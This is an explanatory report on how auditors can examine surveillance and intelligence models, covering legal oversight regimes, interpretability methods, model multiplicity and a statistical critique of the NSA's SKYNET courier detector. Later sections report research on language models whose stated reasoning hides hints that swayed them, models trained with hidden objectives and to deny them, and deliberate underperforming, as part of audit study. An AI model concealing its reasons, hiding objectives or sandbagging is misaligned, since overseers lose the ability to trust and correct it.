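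In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum and an accompanying framework that required agencies to list their high-impact AI uses, assess the risks, test the systems and train the staff who rely on them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the memorandum and told officials to review everything agencies had adopted under the order. This did not automatically revoke the memorandum. The White House's general AI rules for federal agencies, issued in April 2025, do not cover AI in national security systems. An auditor should therefore get written confirmation of which rules the agency considered binding on the date of the flag, including any classified rules that replaced the memorandum.

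### What an auditor can demand

| Regime | What an auditor or oversight body can ask for | What the regime lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU passenger data | The criteria, the databases, the operation of the programs, the rules for human review, and records of processing and review | A limit on false alarms |
| EU conditions for metadata analysis | The order and its end date, evidence of a serious threat, and proof that the models are specific, reliable and non-discriminatory | Reach over agencies that collect without the help of telecommunications companies |
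| French intelligence algorithms | For the CNCTR: detection parameters, direct access to the processing, notice of changes, and the number and relevance of flags at renewal | A published method for judging learned criteria |
| German police data analysis | A law that limits the analysis, the danger that justified it, and the origin of the data | A fixed accuracy standard |
| US Section 702 | The approved procedures, the reasons for each target and query, and records of violations | A public standard for the accuracy of tools that label or suggest |
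| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Warrants, operational purposes, and the necessity and proportionality of each selection | A separate test for learned criteria |
| US executive rules on national-security AI | Where the 2024 framework still applies: the list of high-impact uses, risk assessments and test results | Permanence, since a president can withdraw them |

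## Finding out what the model has learned to look for

Suppose an auditor has used these powers to get the training data, the feature list and a working copy of a model that scores phones by how much they resemble couriers' phones. She still doesn't know the model's criteria. Before she tries to explain any scores, she should find out what the labels and features stand for. Even a perfect account of how the model predicts "courier" is of little use if she doesn't know what the labellers meant by the word.

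### What the labels and features stand for

Training teaches a model to predict its labels, and the labels may not measure what the agency wants to know. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes healthcare software that predicts the cost of a patient's care and uses the prediction as a measure of illness. Even if the cost predictions are unbiased, the software can rate minority patients as healthier than they are, because they often have less access to care and so less is spent on them. A courier model could go wrong in the same way. If the agency labelled a phone "courier" whenever an informer named its owner, the model learned to predict which people informers name.

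Labelling outcomes accurately can take a lot of work. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. A return to prison does not always mean a new crime, because courts are slow and some people return for crimes they committed before their first sentence. The researchers therefore wrote a program that labelled cases using the legal definition of reoffending. Specialists at the Catalan justice department checked samples of the labels and explained the mistakes, and the researchers revised the program until the two sides agreed. This produced about 17,500 labelled releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data. The researchers rejected re-arrest as a simpler label because an arrest is not a conviction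 and arrest rates often differ between groups.

An intelligence agency can seldom do as well, since few suspected couriers stand trial. The auditor can still draw a sample of labelled phones, have two analysts label them again from the original evidence, and count how often they agree. Shen and colleagues list agreement between labellers among the checks experts already know how to run, but add that nobody can yet reliably predict how a given level of disagreement will affect the finished system.

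For each feature, the auditor should ask what behaviour produces it and who else behaves that way. Couriers use many cell towers in a week, but so do taxi drivers and nurses who visit patients at home. Some features also contain the labeller's judgment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The equivalent for phones would be a feature like "number of times an analyst has looked up this number". It would do very well on the test set, because analysts had looked up all the known couriers, but it would mostly reproduce earlier suspicions.

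### A model simple enough to read

The most direct way to learn a model's criteria is to use a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that agencies and companies should do this for all serious decisions. She calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity, and finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data form a table of meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts equally well.

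She also found that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results let her team correct the data and drop false assumptions.

The Catalan study supports her. Singh and Castillo trained a scoring system that adds small whole-number points, and compared it with boosted trees, a more complex kind of model that an outside audit had recommended. They averaged the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that each model classified correctly. The scoring system reached 70.0% and the boosted trees 70.7%. The researchers also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise anyone's score. An agency that scores people from phone data could likewise require that a call to a known selector never lower a score.

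A readable model can still perform badly. RisCanvi is a weighted sum of 43 features, and in the same test it missed 84% of the people who went back to prison. Someone could read its weights without noticing this. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features. She concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and the same is probably true of recorded speech and free text. But call metadata is easy to put in a table, so her argument applies to it directly.

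### A surrogate that agrees 99.94% of the time

If the agency already runs an opaque model, the auditor can fit a surrogate to it. She runs the model on data from many phones, records which ones it flags, and trains a simple model to predict those flags. The surrogate might be a rule such as "flag phones that used more than 30 towers in a week and made most of their calls at night". The surrogate's fidelity is the share of phones on which it agrees with the original model.

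Fidelity, the share of cases in which a surrogate agrees with the model, is easy to misread when flags are rare. Suppose the model flags 10,000 of 10 million selectors. A useless surrogate that flags nobody agrees with the model on 99.9% of selectors, while a rule that captures 7,000 of the flags and wrongly adds 3,000 others agrees on 99.94%.

| | Surrogate that flags nobody | Rule |
|---|---|---|
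| Model's flags reproduced | 0 | 7,000 |
| Model's flags missed | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Phones that only the surrogate flags | 0 | 3,000 |
| Agreement on all 10 million | 99.9% | 99.94% |
| Share of the model's flags reproduced | 0% | 70% |

An agency could truthfully report that it has explained its model with 99.94% fidelity, even though the surrogate rule does not explain why the model flagged 3,000 phones, which belong to 30% of the people who most need an explanation. The auditor should ask what share of the model's flags the surrogate reproduces, and what share of the surrogate's flags the model also makes. Both are 70% here.

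The mismatches are worth examining one by one. The 3,000 phones the rule missed may meet a second criterion, perhaps frequent SIM card changes. The model did not flag the 3,000 extra phones even though they match the rule, so it probably also uses something that lowers a phone's score, such as a long-standing contract with a delivery company.

Even a surrogate that reproduced every flag could use different criteria from the original model. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a simple model that included race to the scores from COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She argues that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate based on race could match its predictions while calculating them differently. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations". In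 court, the law may require an official to make the criteria understandable, and an official who presents the surrogate's rule as the reason for a flag may be giving a false reason.

### Dividing one score among the features

Feature attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to the score of a single case, such as one phone. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here, the method divides the difference between the phone's score and the average score among the features.

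Take a model with two features, the number of towers a phone used and its share of night calls. Suppose it gives these scores:

- 0.10 on average, with neither feature known;
- 0.30 if it receives only this phone's tower count;
- 0.20 if it receives only this phone's night calls;
- 0.80 if it receives both.

A feature's contribution depends on whether it comes first or second, so the method works out both orders and takes the average.

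*Towers: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.20)] = ½ × (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.40*

*Night calls: ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.30)] = ½ × (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.30*

The two values add up to 0.70, the gap between 0.10 and 0.80. The method's main attraction is that it accounts for the whole score.

But a reader who sees "towers 0.40, night calls 0.30" would not guess the actual criterion. Towers alone add 0.20 and night calls alone add 0.10, which would bring the phone's score to only 0.40. The other 0.40 comes from having both together, and the method splits it equally between the two features. With a threshold of 0.50, the model flags phones that have both features but not phones that have only one.

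The values also depend on the comparison group. Using 40 towers a week is remarkable compared with the average phone in the country, but it may contribute almost nothing when the comparison group is lorry drivers' phones. To simulate not knowing a feature, the software usually fills in data from other phones, which can create impossible combinations, such as a phone that used 40 towers without leaving its village. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to score, so most programs estimate the values from a sample of them.

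Attribution for image models takes the form of a heat map showing which parts of a picture influenced the result. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the heat map supporting the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one supporting "transverse flute". An auditor can use such a map to see which part of a satellite image mattered, but not how the model interpreted it.

### Changing one input

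A counterfactual test changes one thing about a case and runs the model again. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation and build matched sets for it. To test a program that scores how similar two sentences are, they compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A difference between the two scores shows an association between the profession and one gender.

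For a flagged phone, the auditor might reduce the tower count from 40 to 15 and leave every other input unchanged. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.20, she has direct evidence that the tower count affected this flag. She can do this without knowing how the model works, as long as she has permission to run it.

Changing one feature at a time can mislead an auditor when one feature can replace another. Suppose a model flags any phone with either many night calls or a recent change of SIM card, and a phone has both. Removing either one leaves the flag in place, so the auditor would conclude that neither matters. She has to test pairs as well, and with many features she cannot test every combination. She should also avoid reading the result as a fact about people, because it shows how the model responds to an edited record. A real person who travelled less would probably make different calls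 too.

### Testing for proxies

To find out whether other features stand in for a deleted trait such as religion, an auditor can take three steps:

- Train a separate model to predict the protected trait from the features that remain. If it does much better than guessing, the information is still there. This doesn't prove that the agency's model uses it.
- Compare how often the model flags each group, and how often it wrongly flags people in each group. This shows a difference in results but not its cause.
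- Remove the suspected proxy, for example by replacing exact tower locations with districts, retrain the model, and see whether the difference shrinks. If it does, the proxy probably contributed, though the retrained model may also have found another one.

The comparison between groups usually matters most in law. It also lets the auditor ask whether the agency had a fairer alternative. Singh and Castillo split released prisoners into groups by age, sex and nationality, and measured the largest difference in false alarm rate between any two groups. In the test year, that difference was 11.4 percentage points for the boosted trees and 2.5 for the scoring system. The two were almost equally accurate, so an agency with these results would have to explain why it chose the boosted trees.

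The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. On the training data the order was reversed, with 17.8 points for the boosted trees and 30.1 for the scoring system. Groups can also be very small. Only 655 of the 17,542 releases were of women, so a rate for young foreign women would be based on few cases, and a handful of errors could create or hide a large gap.

### Inspecting the inside of a network

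A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. An auditor can train a small model, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as whether a phone is near a border. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into components, only a few of which are active at once. People then try to name each component by looking at the cases that activate it.

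A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain the information, but not that the information affects the score. To test that, the auditor has to change the relevant activations and see whether the score changes. The names people give components are also only interpretations, and a component labelled "smuggling" might respond to any text about harbours.

### Equally good models with different criteria

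Each of these methods describes a single trained model, but the same training process could often have produced other models that use different criteria and perform equally well on the test. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification.

Researchers trained a language model called BERT five times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models scored similarly on accuracy, between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured how closely each model's gender associations for professions followed the actual share of women in those jobs. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little to do with accuracy. An ordinary test set would therefore not have distinguished the models that relied heavily on gender from those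 that relied on it much less.

Another experiment compared ten models for detecting eye disease that also differed only in their random seed. They performed similarly on pictures from the types of camera in the training data, but varied more on pictures from a type that was missing from it. A model that uses phone data might likewise pass every test and then behave unpredictably when a new network operator starts service.

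*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures how much people's individual results depend on the choice between models of similar accuracy. It compares the most accurate model with its competitors, the models whose error rates are within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. "Discrepancy" is the largest share of people whose result would change if the developer replaced the best model with a single competitor. "Ambiguity" is the share of people whose result would change under at least one competitor. On COMPAS data, with a tolerance of one percentage point, the discrepancy was over 17% and the ambiguity was 44%.

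They also prove that the discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance. When targets are rare, even a low limit allows two models to flag entirely different cases. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million phones belong to couriers. One model flags 10,000 phones, including 5,000 of the couriers'. A second flags 10,000 other phones, including the couriers' remaining 5,000. Each model misses 5,000 couriers' phones and wrongly flags 5,000 others, so both are 99.9% accurate. They disagree on only 0.2% of phones, which is within the limit, but no phone is on both lists.

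Real models may differ much less in their results. Singh and Castillo collected 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar fairness. Two of them picked at random gave the same person the same result 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, but the points they assigned to each feature varied widely. A person's result therefore rarely depended on which model the developers picked, but it is hard to explain, because 78 different scoring rules could each be given as the reason. Singh and Castillo suggest that these models agreed more than those in earlier work partly because they also had to meet the fairness and rehabilitation requirements.

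Models disagree mostly about people near the threshold. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, who found that the disagreement also falls disproportionately on minorities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that models that agree on every yes or no can still give the same person very different scores. This matters to an agency that ranks phones by score and sends analysts the top 500.

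An auditor can measure how arbitrary one person's flag is. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes retraining the model many times and counting how many of the resulting models flag the person. If 290 of 500 comparable models flag a phone and 210 do not, the phone's "conflict ratio" is 210 divided by 500, or 0.42. The ratio reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the models split evenly.

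The number of models matters less than how they differ. In an experiment with invented data, retraining 10,000 times on the same examples missed much of the disagreement, while training 200 models on resampled data revealed most of it. On COMPAS data, 48% of people received at least one conflicting result from a set of 500 models. A complete search of more than two million small decision trees put the figure at 52%. A ratio above zero therefore proves that comparable models disagree about someone, but an auditor who gets zero may simply not have trained a model that disagrees.

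She also has to decide which models count as comparable. She can use the agency's own model as the reference, since *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) requires only that the reference perform satisfactorily. She should compare the models on precision and miss rate, because a model that flags nobody would count as comparable if she used overall accuracy.

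One response to a high conflict ratio is Singh and Castillo's policy of giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the comparable models produces. In their test, this cut the false alarm rate from 43.0% for a single scoring system to 27.8%, but raised the miss rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. They defend the policy on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. An agency looking for attackers will object to the extra misses, but it could still treat a flag with a high conflict ratio as weaker evidence and require more before acting on it.

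*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, cites Creel and Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is a moral problem only if some other right makes it one. People under surveillance have such a right, because surveillance interferes with their privacy. A model's output is a poor justification for reading someone's messages if another run of the same training program would not have flagged that person.

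A developer who knows which explanation method an auditor will use can also deliberately build a system whose explanations mislead the auditor.

### How a written criterion gets its meaning

A large language model can also apply a criterion that an analyst has typed, such as "flag the report if it describes a likely courier". Software sends the model this sentence with each incoming report. The model breaks the text into fragments, converts them to numbers, and calculates how likely each possible fragment is to come next. If "yes" is more probable than "no", the software flags the report.

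The sentence does not specify whether a courier delivers parcels or carries cash for an armed group, or whether "likely" means a chance of 20% or 80%. The model's weights determine both, so in practice "likely courier" means whatever set of reports this version of the model answers with "yes".

An auditor can map that set with counterfactual tests. She might write 200 short reports about invented people and change one detail at a time, replacing a Spanish name with an Arabic one, a teacher with a driver, or a car with a motorbike. If changing only the name changes the answer, the working criterion includes the name, even if the sentence doesn't mention it. She should also reword the instruction. If switching to "probable messenger" changes the answers for 30 of the 200 reports, the result depends on a choice of words that the analyst probably made without much thought. A longer definition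 with examples should reduce this problem, but she would have to rerun the tests to confirm that.

### Whether the stated reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agency may offer this text as the explanation for a flag. Researchers test such explanations by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint must have had an effect, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

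*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning mentioned that influence in 25% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across these models. A model's training method and family predicted the rate better than its size did.

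The type of hint also mattered. Across all the models, the reasoning disclosed the influence of sycophancy hints, which suggest what the user would like to hear, in 53.9% of cases, compared with 35.5% for consistency hints. An intelligence file is full of potential hints of this kind, such as a note that the last shift had already marked the man as a courier.

Young also compared the models' preliminary reasoning with the answers they gave users. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. An agency that stores only the answers would therefore discard most of this evidence. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

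Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can leave out a hint and still describe part of the real reasoning. In their tests, mostly on small models, the hint method classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those explanations with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the reasoning had contributed something. They also generated many explanations for the same question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor's opinion was close to 90%, though for the other two models it stayed below 50%. Hints hidden in the formatting or in technical tags hardly ever came up, however many explanations the researchers generated.

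Their objection is right about what "unfaithful" means, but it doesn't help an auditor much. If the note from the last shift determined the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the reviewer is missing the fact she most needed, whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete. An improper factor mentioned in the stated reasoning gives her a useful lead, but if the reasoning doesn't mention the factor, she should remove it from the file and run the model again.

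### Searching for hidden objectives

A supplier's model might also have a tendency that nobody at the agency knows to test for. Researchers have studied this problem by training such tendencies into models on purpose and asking others to find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier exercises of this kind with human auditors. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could only send prompts and read answers failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

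*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with software so that researchers can repeat the game. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which should worry any agency that uses such a model to summarise foreign news. Another was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right, and they ran each combination of target and tool 16 times.

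The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied document openings, which the target then continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Tools that inspect activations did less well, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with some targets. For one group of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the autoencoder and 8 of 16 with it.

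Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents describing it were easier to expose than models that learned it from example conversations. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor rarely knows how an undesirable tendency got into a supplier's model, so she can't tell what success rate to expect.

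The experiment could understate how well the tools work, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger investigator might use them better. It could also overstate how well they work, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that a deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged during ordinary training. Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the investigator missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. An auditor who searches this way and finds nothing should therefore report which tests she ran, not that the model has no hidden objective.

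## Measuring errors when real targets are rare

An auditor has to count a model's errors to learn how often it selects the wrong people, even if she knows what criteria it uses. In intelligence work, this can mean testing the model on a handful of confirmed targets and tens of millions of other people.

Agencies rarely publish such counts, but Edward Snowden leaked one detailed example, a 20-slide NSA presentation dated June 2012, which The Intercept published in 2015. *SKYNET* (2015) describes how the agency's analysts searched Pakistani mobile-phone metadata for Al Qaeda couriers, and it reports the search's error rates.

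### Seven phones among 55 million

The analysts started with seven phone identities belonging to couriers for Al Qaeda's senior leaders. Each identity was a phone number paired with the identity number of its SIM card. The analysts wanted to find other people who used phones similarly, without following calls outward from the seven. They computed 80 features per phone. One slide shows that the couriers' phones used more cell towers than typical Pakistani phones. The Intercept (2015) describes a second presentation listing other suspicious behaviours, such as frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets, receiving calls without making any, and travelling overnight.

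To test a detector, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers' phones and checked how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this until each phone had been left out once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 random Pakistani selectors and assumed that none belonged to a target.

The first detector averaged the couriers' features and scored other phones by their closeness to that average. The second was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In the standard version, the program builds each tree from a random draw of the training phones and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each branch, so one tree might start with cell towers and another with night calls. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. A single tree tends to fit oddities in its training examples, and averaging many different trees cancels out much of this. But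 averaging does not add couriers to the training data, and because the program draws phones with replacement, a typical tree would be trained on only about four of the six.

The analysts measured false alarms at the threshold where the detector missed half the couriers. They later added training labels from the agency's own reports. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to the roughly 55 million selectors the analysts later scored. The final column also assumes that 1,000 of those selectors belonged to couriers.

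| Detector | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | False flags among 55 million | Precision with 1,000 real couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million | 0.005% |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| Random forest, with added labels | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |

Measured error rates also depend on the comparison group. In early experiments with the first detector, the equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where false alarm and miss rates are equal) was between 10% and 20%. Performance was much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. An auditor should find out who the "non-targets" were before relying on any percentage.

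### A small share of a very large number

A false alarm rate of 0.008% sounds excellent, but precision stays low when real targets are this rare. If each forest finds 500 of 1,000 couriers, its precision is:

*first forest: 500 ÷ (500 + 99,000) ≈ 0.5%*

*second forest: 500 ÷ (500 + 4,400) ≈ 10%*

Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, and the agency probably didn't know either. The answer changes a great deal with the guess:

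| Real couriers among 55 million selectors | Precision at a 0.18% false alarm rate | Precision at a 0.008% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Press accounts concentrated on the figure of 99,000 false positives. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports this number, which is arithmetically correct for the first forest. But it is not a count of people the NSA flagged, because the slides do not show the agency acting on everyone above that threshold. The analysts looked at the 500 highest-scoring selectors, which could include at most 500 false positives.

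The shorter list may well have been more precise, but the test could not measure the difference. Five hundred out of 55 million is fewer than one in 100,000, so only about one phone in a random sample of 100,000 would score high enough to make the list. An auditor who receives an error rate for one threshold and a list produced with another should ask for a new test at the list's threshold, on a larger sample.

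### How little seven couriers establish

Because seven is an odd number, a 50% miss rate here must mean that the detector found three or four couriers, or that the figure was interpolated between those two results. If it found four, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from about 18% to 90%. If the true share were 18%, the detector would still find four or more of seven couriers about one time in 40, and if it were 90%, it would find four or fewer equally often.

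With 1,000 real couriers, the second forest might therefore find between about 180 and 900 of them, and its precision could be between 4% and 17%. The analysts would have needed about 100 couriers to estimate the share of couriers it finds to within ten percentage points.

Even that wide interval is valid only if the seven were a random sample of couriers. But they were the couriers the NSA had identified, who may have been more careless than the rest. The count in the slides is also of phone identities, not people. If one man used two of the phones, or two couriers travelled together, hiding one phone left nearly identical records in the training data.

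The false alarm rate is also unreliable. The threshold is roughly the score of the middle courier, so the rate is roughly the share of random phones that scored higher than that courier's phone. If that courier had stayed at home for a month, the rate could have been very different. The rate is also based on only eight phones, which is 0.008% of 100,000. Chance variation in the sample alone gives a range of about 3.5 to 16 phones, or 1,900 to 8,700 false flags among 55 million.

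The true false-alarm rate may be lower than measured, because some of the random phones presumed innocent could belong to couriers. With 1,000 couriers in the pool, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two, which would barely change the result. With 10,000, it would contain about 18, and a detector that finds half of them would flag nine, enough to account for all eight false alarms.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism of the NSA's SKYNET program. Popular Science quotes him as saying that there are very few known terrorists for training and testing, and that the NSA's assessment is worthless "if they are using the same records" for both. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reports that the agency does not appear to have tested the program on new data.

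Ball's condition does not hold for the couriers, because the analysts left each one out of the training data before testing the forest on it. It might hold for the random phones. The slides don't establish that the analysts used separate samples of these phones to train the forest and to count false alarms. Using the same sample for both would make the false alarm rate look too low, since a forest usually gives low scores to phones it has already learned as non-couriers. The slides support Ball's more measured comments to SC Magazine, where he called the random forest a good algorithm but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

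### Confirming one suspicion with another

To get more training examples, the analysts searched the NSA's Anchory archive for reports that contained a particular office code and the word "courier". They extracted the phone numbers and kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

A number in such a report might belong to a courier, his brother, or someone the report clears. The travel filter may have removed some of the numbers that didn't belong to couriers, but it also selected the new labels by the same behaviour that the model measures. A border agency would do something similar if it picked its example smugglers from people who had paid cash and then concluded that paying cash was a strong sign of smuggling.

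The fall from 0.18% to 0.008% could mean different things, depending on which couriers the analysts used in the second test. If they included the new labels, they partly measured whether the forest had learned their own filter. Using only the original seven would have made the comparison fairer, but the sample would have been just as small.

Another measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse when the analysts added the labels, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, so higher is better. With seven couriers, one in second place and six far down the list would give about 1/14. The closing slide lists the improved false alarm rate next to a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which is closer to the result without the added labels. An auditor should insist on getting every measure for the same version of the model.

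The analysts then scored all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the highest-scoring ones were already "tasked", meaning the agency had selected them for surveillance. With the added labels, 6 of the top 100 selectors were tasked, compared with 0.13 expected by chance, and 21 of the top 500, compared with 0.64. The analysts concluded that they were on the right track.

Luck cannot plausibly explain six tasked selectors. The forest clearly gave high scores to the kinds of phones that interested NSA analysts, but the agency tasks phones for many reasons. If the analysts calculated the chance figures over the whole pool, those figures imply that it contained roughly 70,000 tasked selectors, and nobody supposes that all of them belonged to couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list of top hits includes alleged members of Al Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members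 of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

Some of the tasked selectors may also have been training examples. Phone numbers that appear in intelligence reports are more likely than most to be under surveillance already, and a forest tends to give very high scores to the positive examples it was trained on. If the analysts left those numbers in the pool, part of the rise from one tasked selector in the top 100 to six came from phones that were already in the training data.

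The untasked phones at the top did not count against the detector either. Another slide presents "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" as discoveries. Since tasked phones were treated as confirmation and untasked ones as new leads, no result could have shown that the model was wrong. The problem gets worse if the agency tasks the new leads and later trains on them.

For a fairer test, someone could mix a random sample of the top 500 with phones of other frequent travellers, hide the scores, and ask analysts to judge each phone from evidence other than travel. If the analysts found no more couriers in the top-500 sample than among the other travellers, the detector would have failed.

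### The journalist near the top of the list

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide gives his terrorist watch list number, calls him a member of Al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. The presentation contains no evidence for the claim, and the NSA declined to explain it. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, received his taped messages, and travelled to meet militants for his reporting. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) said that treating such newsgathering as evidence of terrorism could deter other reporters. A model that uses only movements and calls is unlikely to distinguish a courier from a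 reporter who covers the militants couriers work for.

Zaidan already had a watch-list number when SKYNET flagged him, so the government probably had an earlier file on him. The slide shows that earlier suspicion beside the model's result as if it confirmed the result, though both may have come from the same meetings and journeys.

Flagging Zaidan could have been useful even if he was only a journalist, because monitoring his phone might have led the NSA to bin Laden. Files from bin Laden's compound show that he discussed Zaidan's planned documentary with his deputies and worried about secret monitoring of journalists, especially Zaidan. But "may lead us to a courier's employer" is a different targeting criterion from "is a courier". It needs its own legal justification, particularly when it exposes a reporter's sources, and the NSA cannot count someone who meets it as a courier it has found.

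The SKYNET slides do not show any flag leading to a drone strike, though some press reports raised the possibility, and Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls it unlikely that the program selected targets alone, and more likely that people weighed metadata analysis as one of several sources. When Zaidan sued the US government, a federal judge ruled that his appearance in the SKYNET document did not make it plausible that he was on a kill list, and found that he had no standing.

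Just Security adds that using several sources doesn't remove the doubt, because each is uncertain and nobody outside the program knows how much weight the metadata received. Even a correct result may not be enough, because membership of a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target in war. An auditor therefore can't judge whether 10% precision is acceptable until she knows what happens to the people the system flags.

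### Why misses are so hard to audit

Precision is fairly easy to measure. If a detector flags 4,900 phones, investigators can identify the users of a random 200. If 20 of those users are couriers, precision is about 10%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 15%. The agency would presumably examine flagged phones anyway, so the audit adds little intrusion.

Measuring the miss rate requires finding couriers among the phones that the system did not flag. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million selectors, one selector in 55,000 is a courier's. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* random checks find no couriers, the true rate of couriers in the group being sampled is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

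*3 ÷ n = 1 ÷ 55,000, so n = 165,000*

An auditor who checked 165,000 random phones and found no couriers could conclude only that there are probably no more than 1,000 in the whole pool. She would have confirmed the original assumption about the base rate but learned nothing about how many couriers the detector misses. If it misses 500, she would need to check about 110,000 unflagged phones, on average, to find one of them. She would need to find dozens of missed couriers to get a usable estimate of the miss rate.

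Each check means looking into the contacts and movements of someone nobody has reason to suspect. The 165,000 people would outnumber the second forest's 4,400 false flags by more than 37 to one. At two hours per phone, the work would take one analyst about 180 years. Analysts would also make mistakes. If they mistook one innocent person in 1,000 for a courier, they would report about 165 false couriers along with the roughly three real ones they could expect to find.

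The auditor has better options, though none is complete. She can concentrate her checks just below the threshold, where missed couriers are more likely to be, and correct for this when she calculates the rate. This works only if the scores help predict who is a courier, and it won't reveal couriers who behave quite differently from the known ones. She can also wait for couriers to be found in other ways, such as through an arrest or an informer's tip, and then look up the scores the detector had already given them. If it had flagged 12 out of 40, she could roughly estimate that it misses 70% of couriers of the kind who get caught.

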